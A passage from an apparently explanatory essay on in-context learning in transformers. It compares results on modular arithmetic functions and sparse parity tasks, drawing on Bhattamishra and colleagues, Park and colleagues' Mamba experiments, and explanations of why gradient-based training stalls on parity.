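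Wang and colleagues' result is compatible with the earlier findings of Raventós and colleagues, although Wang and colleagues write that it refutes them. Raventós and colleagues tested new linear functions, whereas Wang and colleagues tested non-linear ones. Later experiments with spherical caps included non-linear functions, but the networks were trained and tested on the same class of functions, so these experiments do not address Wang and colleagues' result either.

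Wang and colleagues also tested new labels and new rules separately. They trained transformers on a linear rule whose output picked a label from the prompt, and changed the set of labels from prompt to prompt. The transformer trained on the widest variety of labels could use labels it had never seen. That transformer failed when they replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one, even though the right label was in the prompt.

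These experiments suggest that a modular network trained only on linear tasks would do badly on the function with the term xy, probably because it would fit the linear function that best matches the examples. But modulo 29, there may be no linear function that fits most of the examples.

### Parity

*Parity functions* use the same arithmetic with a smaller modulus and more variables. The inputs x₁ to xₙ are each 0 or 1, and the answer is

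z = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ mod 2

where the hidden coefficients are also 0 or 1. The coefficients that are 1 mark the hidden positions, and in a *sparse* parity there are only k of them.

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, trained transformers with one to 16 layers to work out such functions from prompts of 140 examples. The table compares their results with the modular tasks. Its third column gives the calculated share of queries that are multiples of an earlier input, which ratio matching could answer. Modulo 2, the only non-zero multiple of an input is the input itself.

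| Family | Possible tasks | Queries that ratio matching can answer | Transformer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two variables mod 29** | 841 | 65% after 31 examples | near-perfect with four layers |
| **Parity, 2 of 10 inputs** | 45 | 13% after 139 examples | 53.7% |
| **Parity, 3 of 20 inputs** | 1,140 | 0.01% after 139 examples | 49.1% |
| **Parity, any of 20 inputs** | 1,048,576 | 0.01% after 139 examples | 50.6% |

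Guessing gives about 50% on the parity tasks, so the transformers learned practically nothing. They trained on functions from the whole family, which has only 45 members when there are two hidden positions among ten inputs. They therefore failed on functions they had seen many times in training, not on unseen tasks.

### Why gradient-like learning fails on parity

Bhattamishra and colleagues connect the failure to a known result about learners that see only averages over the data. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong guess has the same error whether it differs from the right function in one coefficient or in ten, and averages don't reveal which coefficient to change. For parities over n input bits, the number of averages such a learner needs grows exponentially with n. Gradient descent also works with averages, so a transformer whose in-context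 algorithm resembled gradient descent would need an exponential number of steps.

*Gaussian elimination*, which removes unknowns by subtracting equations from one another, needs only about n examples. But each step depends on the one before, while a transformer processes all its inputs in parallel. Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude that transformers may not be able to carry it out.

The argument may explain the failure with 20 inputs and any number of hidden positions, but not the failure on the smallest family. An ordinary neural network trained by gradient descent on the same number of examples solved the parity of two out of ten inputs almost perfectly. Even comparing the query with its nearest example gave 81.7% accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that gradient-based learning can solve this case and leave open why the transformers failed.

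The smallest family is also within what a transformer can compute. One MLP could work out the parity of each of the 45 pairs of inputs, writing the results as +1 and −1. An attention layer of the simplified kind that von Oswald and colleagues studied could then add up the earlier answers, each weighted by how well its 45 parities match the query's. With 139 examples, the right pair would contribute 139 to the total, and the combined contribution of the other 44 would have a standard deviation of about 78. The sign of the total would be right for about 96% of queries. The obstacle must therefore lie in training, where the gradients became almost zero after a few iterations and gave the weights hardly any signal about how to improve.

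Bhattamishra and colleagues also found that the choice of examples matters. When each prompt began with one example for every hidden position, in which only that input was 1, the transformers were perfectly accurate on the random inputs that followed. They can therefore add the selected inputs modulo 2, and the hard part is finding out from random examples which inputs to select.

### What later work showed

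*Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park et al., 2024) repeated the smallest parity task with a transformer and with Mamba, a network that reads a sequence in order and updates a running summary instead of using attention. The models had roughly the same number of weights, and each trained for 500,000 steps. The transformer again did no better than guessing, but Mamba learned the task, as did a hybrid that kept the attention layers and replaced the MLPs with Mamba blocks.

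This shows that a network can learn to solve parity in context from final answers alone, and that attention does not prevent it. It does not show which part of Mamba makes the difference, or whether Mamba could also handle 20 inputs. Park and colleagues tested only small models on one size of parity.

Written intermediate steps also helped in the parity experiments of Abedsoltan and colleagues. For parities with three hidden positions, a linear classifier could identify each hidden position from the last attention layer between 91% and 100% of the time. The networks therefore seem to have identified the hidden positions one by one. Each written step depends on only one more hidden position than the one before, so the network never has to find the whole combination at once.

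### Why two variables modulo 29 might be easier

The number of possible tasks does not explain why transformers learned the modular functions but not parity. The modular family has 841 tasks, which is between the 45 of the smallest parity family and the 1,140 parities of three out of 20 inputs. A lack of similarity between tasks does not explain it either. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers did worse on classes whose functions were less correlated, and parities came last. But two different modular tasks also agree on only one input pair in 29, the rate expected by chance, and transformers can learn them.

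A more promising explanation is that partial solutions help on the modular task. A network that has learned only to rescale one example can answer about two-thirds of queries at the end of a prompt, and it can then improve by learning to combine examples. With 20 binary inputs, rescaling works for almost no queries, so a network gains little until it can combine several examples correctly.

Combining examples is also much harder for parity. Modulo 29, any two independent examples are enough to answer every query. With 20 input bits, a query is usually the sum of some four earlier inputs, but only around 14 of the roughly 15 million groups of four in a 139-example prompt give the right sum. A network that instead used a fixed set of 20 independent examples would need to add about ten of them on average. Combining examples for parity consists entirely of addition, which the two-layer modular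 networks mostly failed to learn.

This explanation does not cover the parity of two out of ten inputs. Comparing the query with its nearest example would have been a useful first step there, but the transformers did not learn even that. Some of the difference between parity and the modular tasks may come from how researchers built the batches rather than from the functions. The networks of He and colleagues also stalled until the researchers changed how they filled the batches. Bhattamishra and colleagues drew a new function and new inputs for every prompt, which is close to the arrangement that failed in the modular setting.
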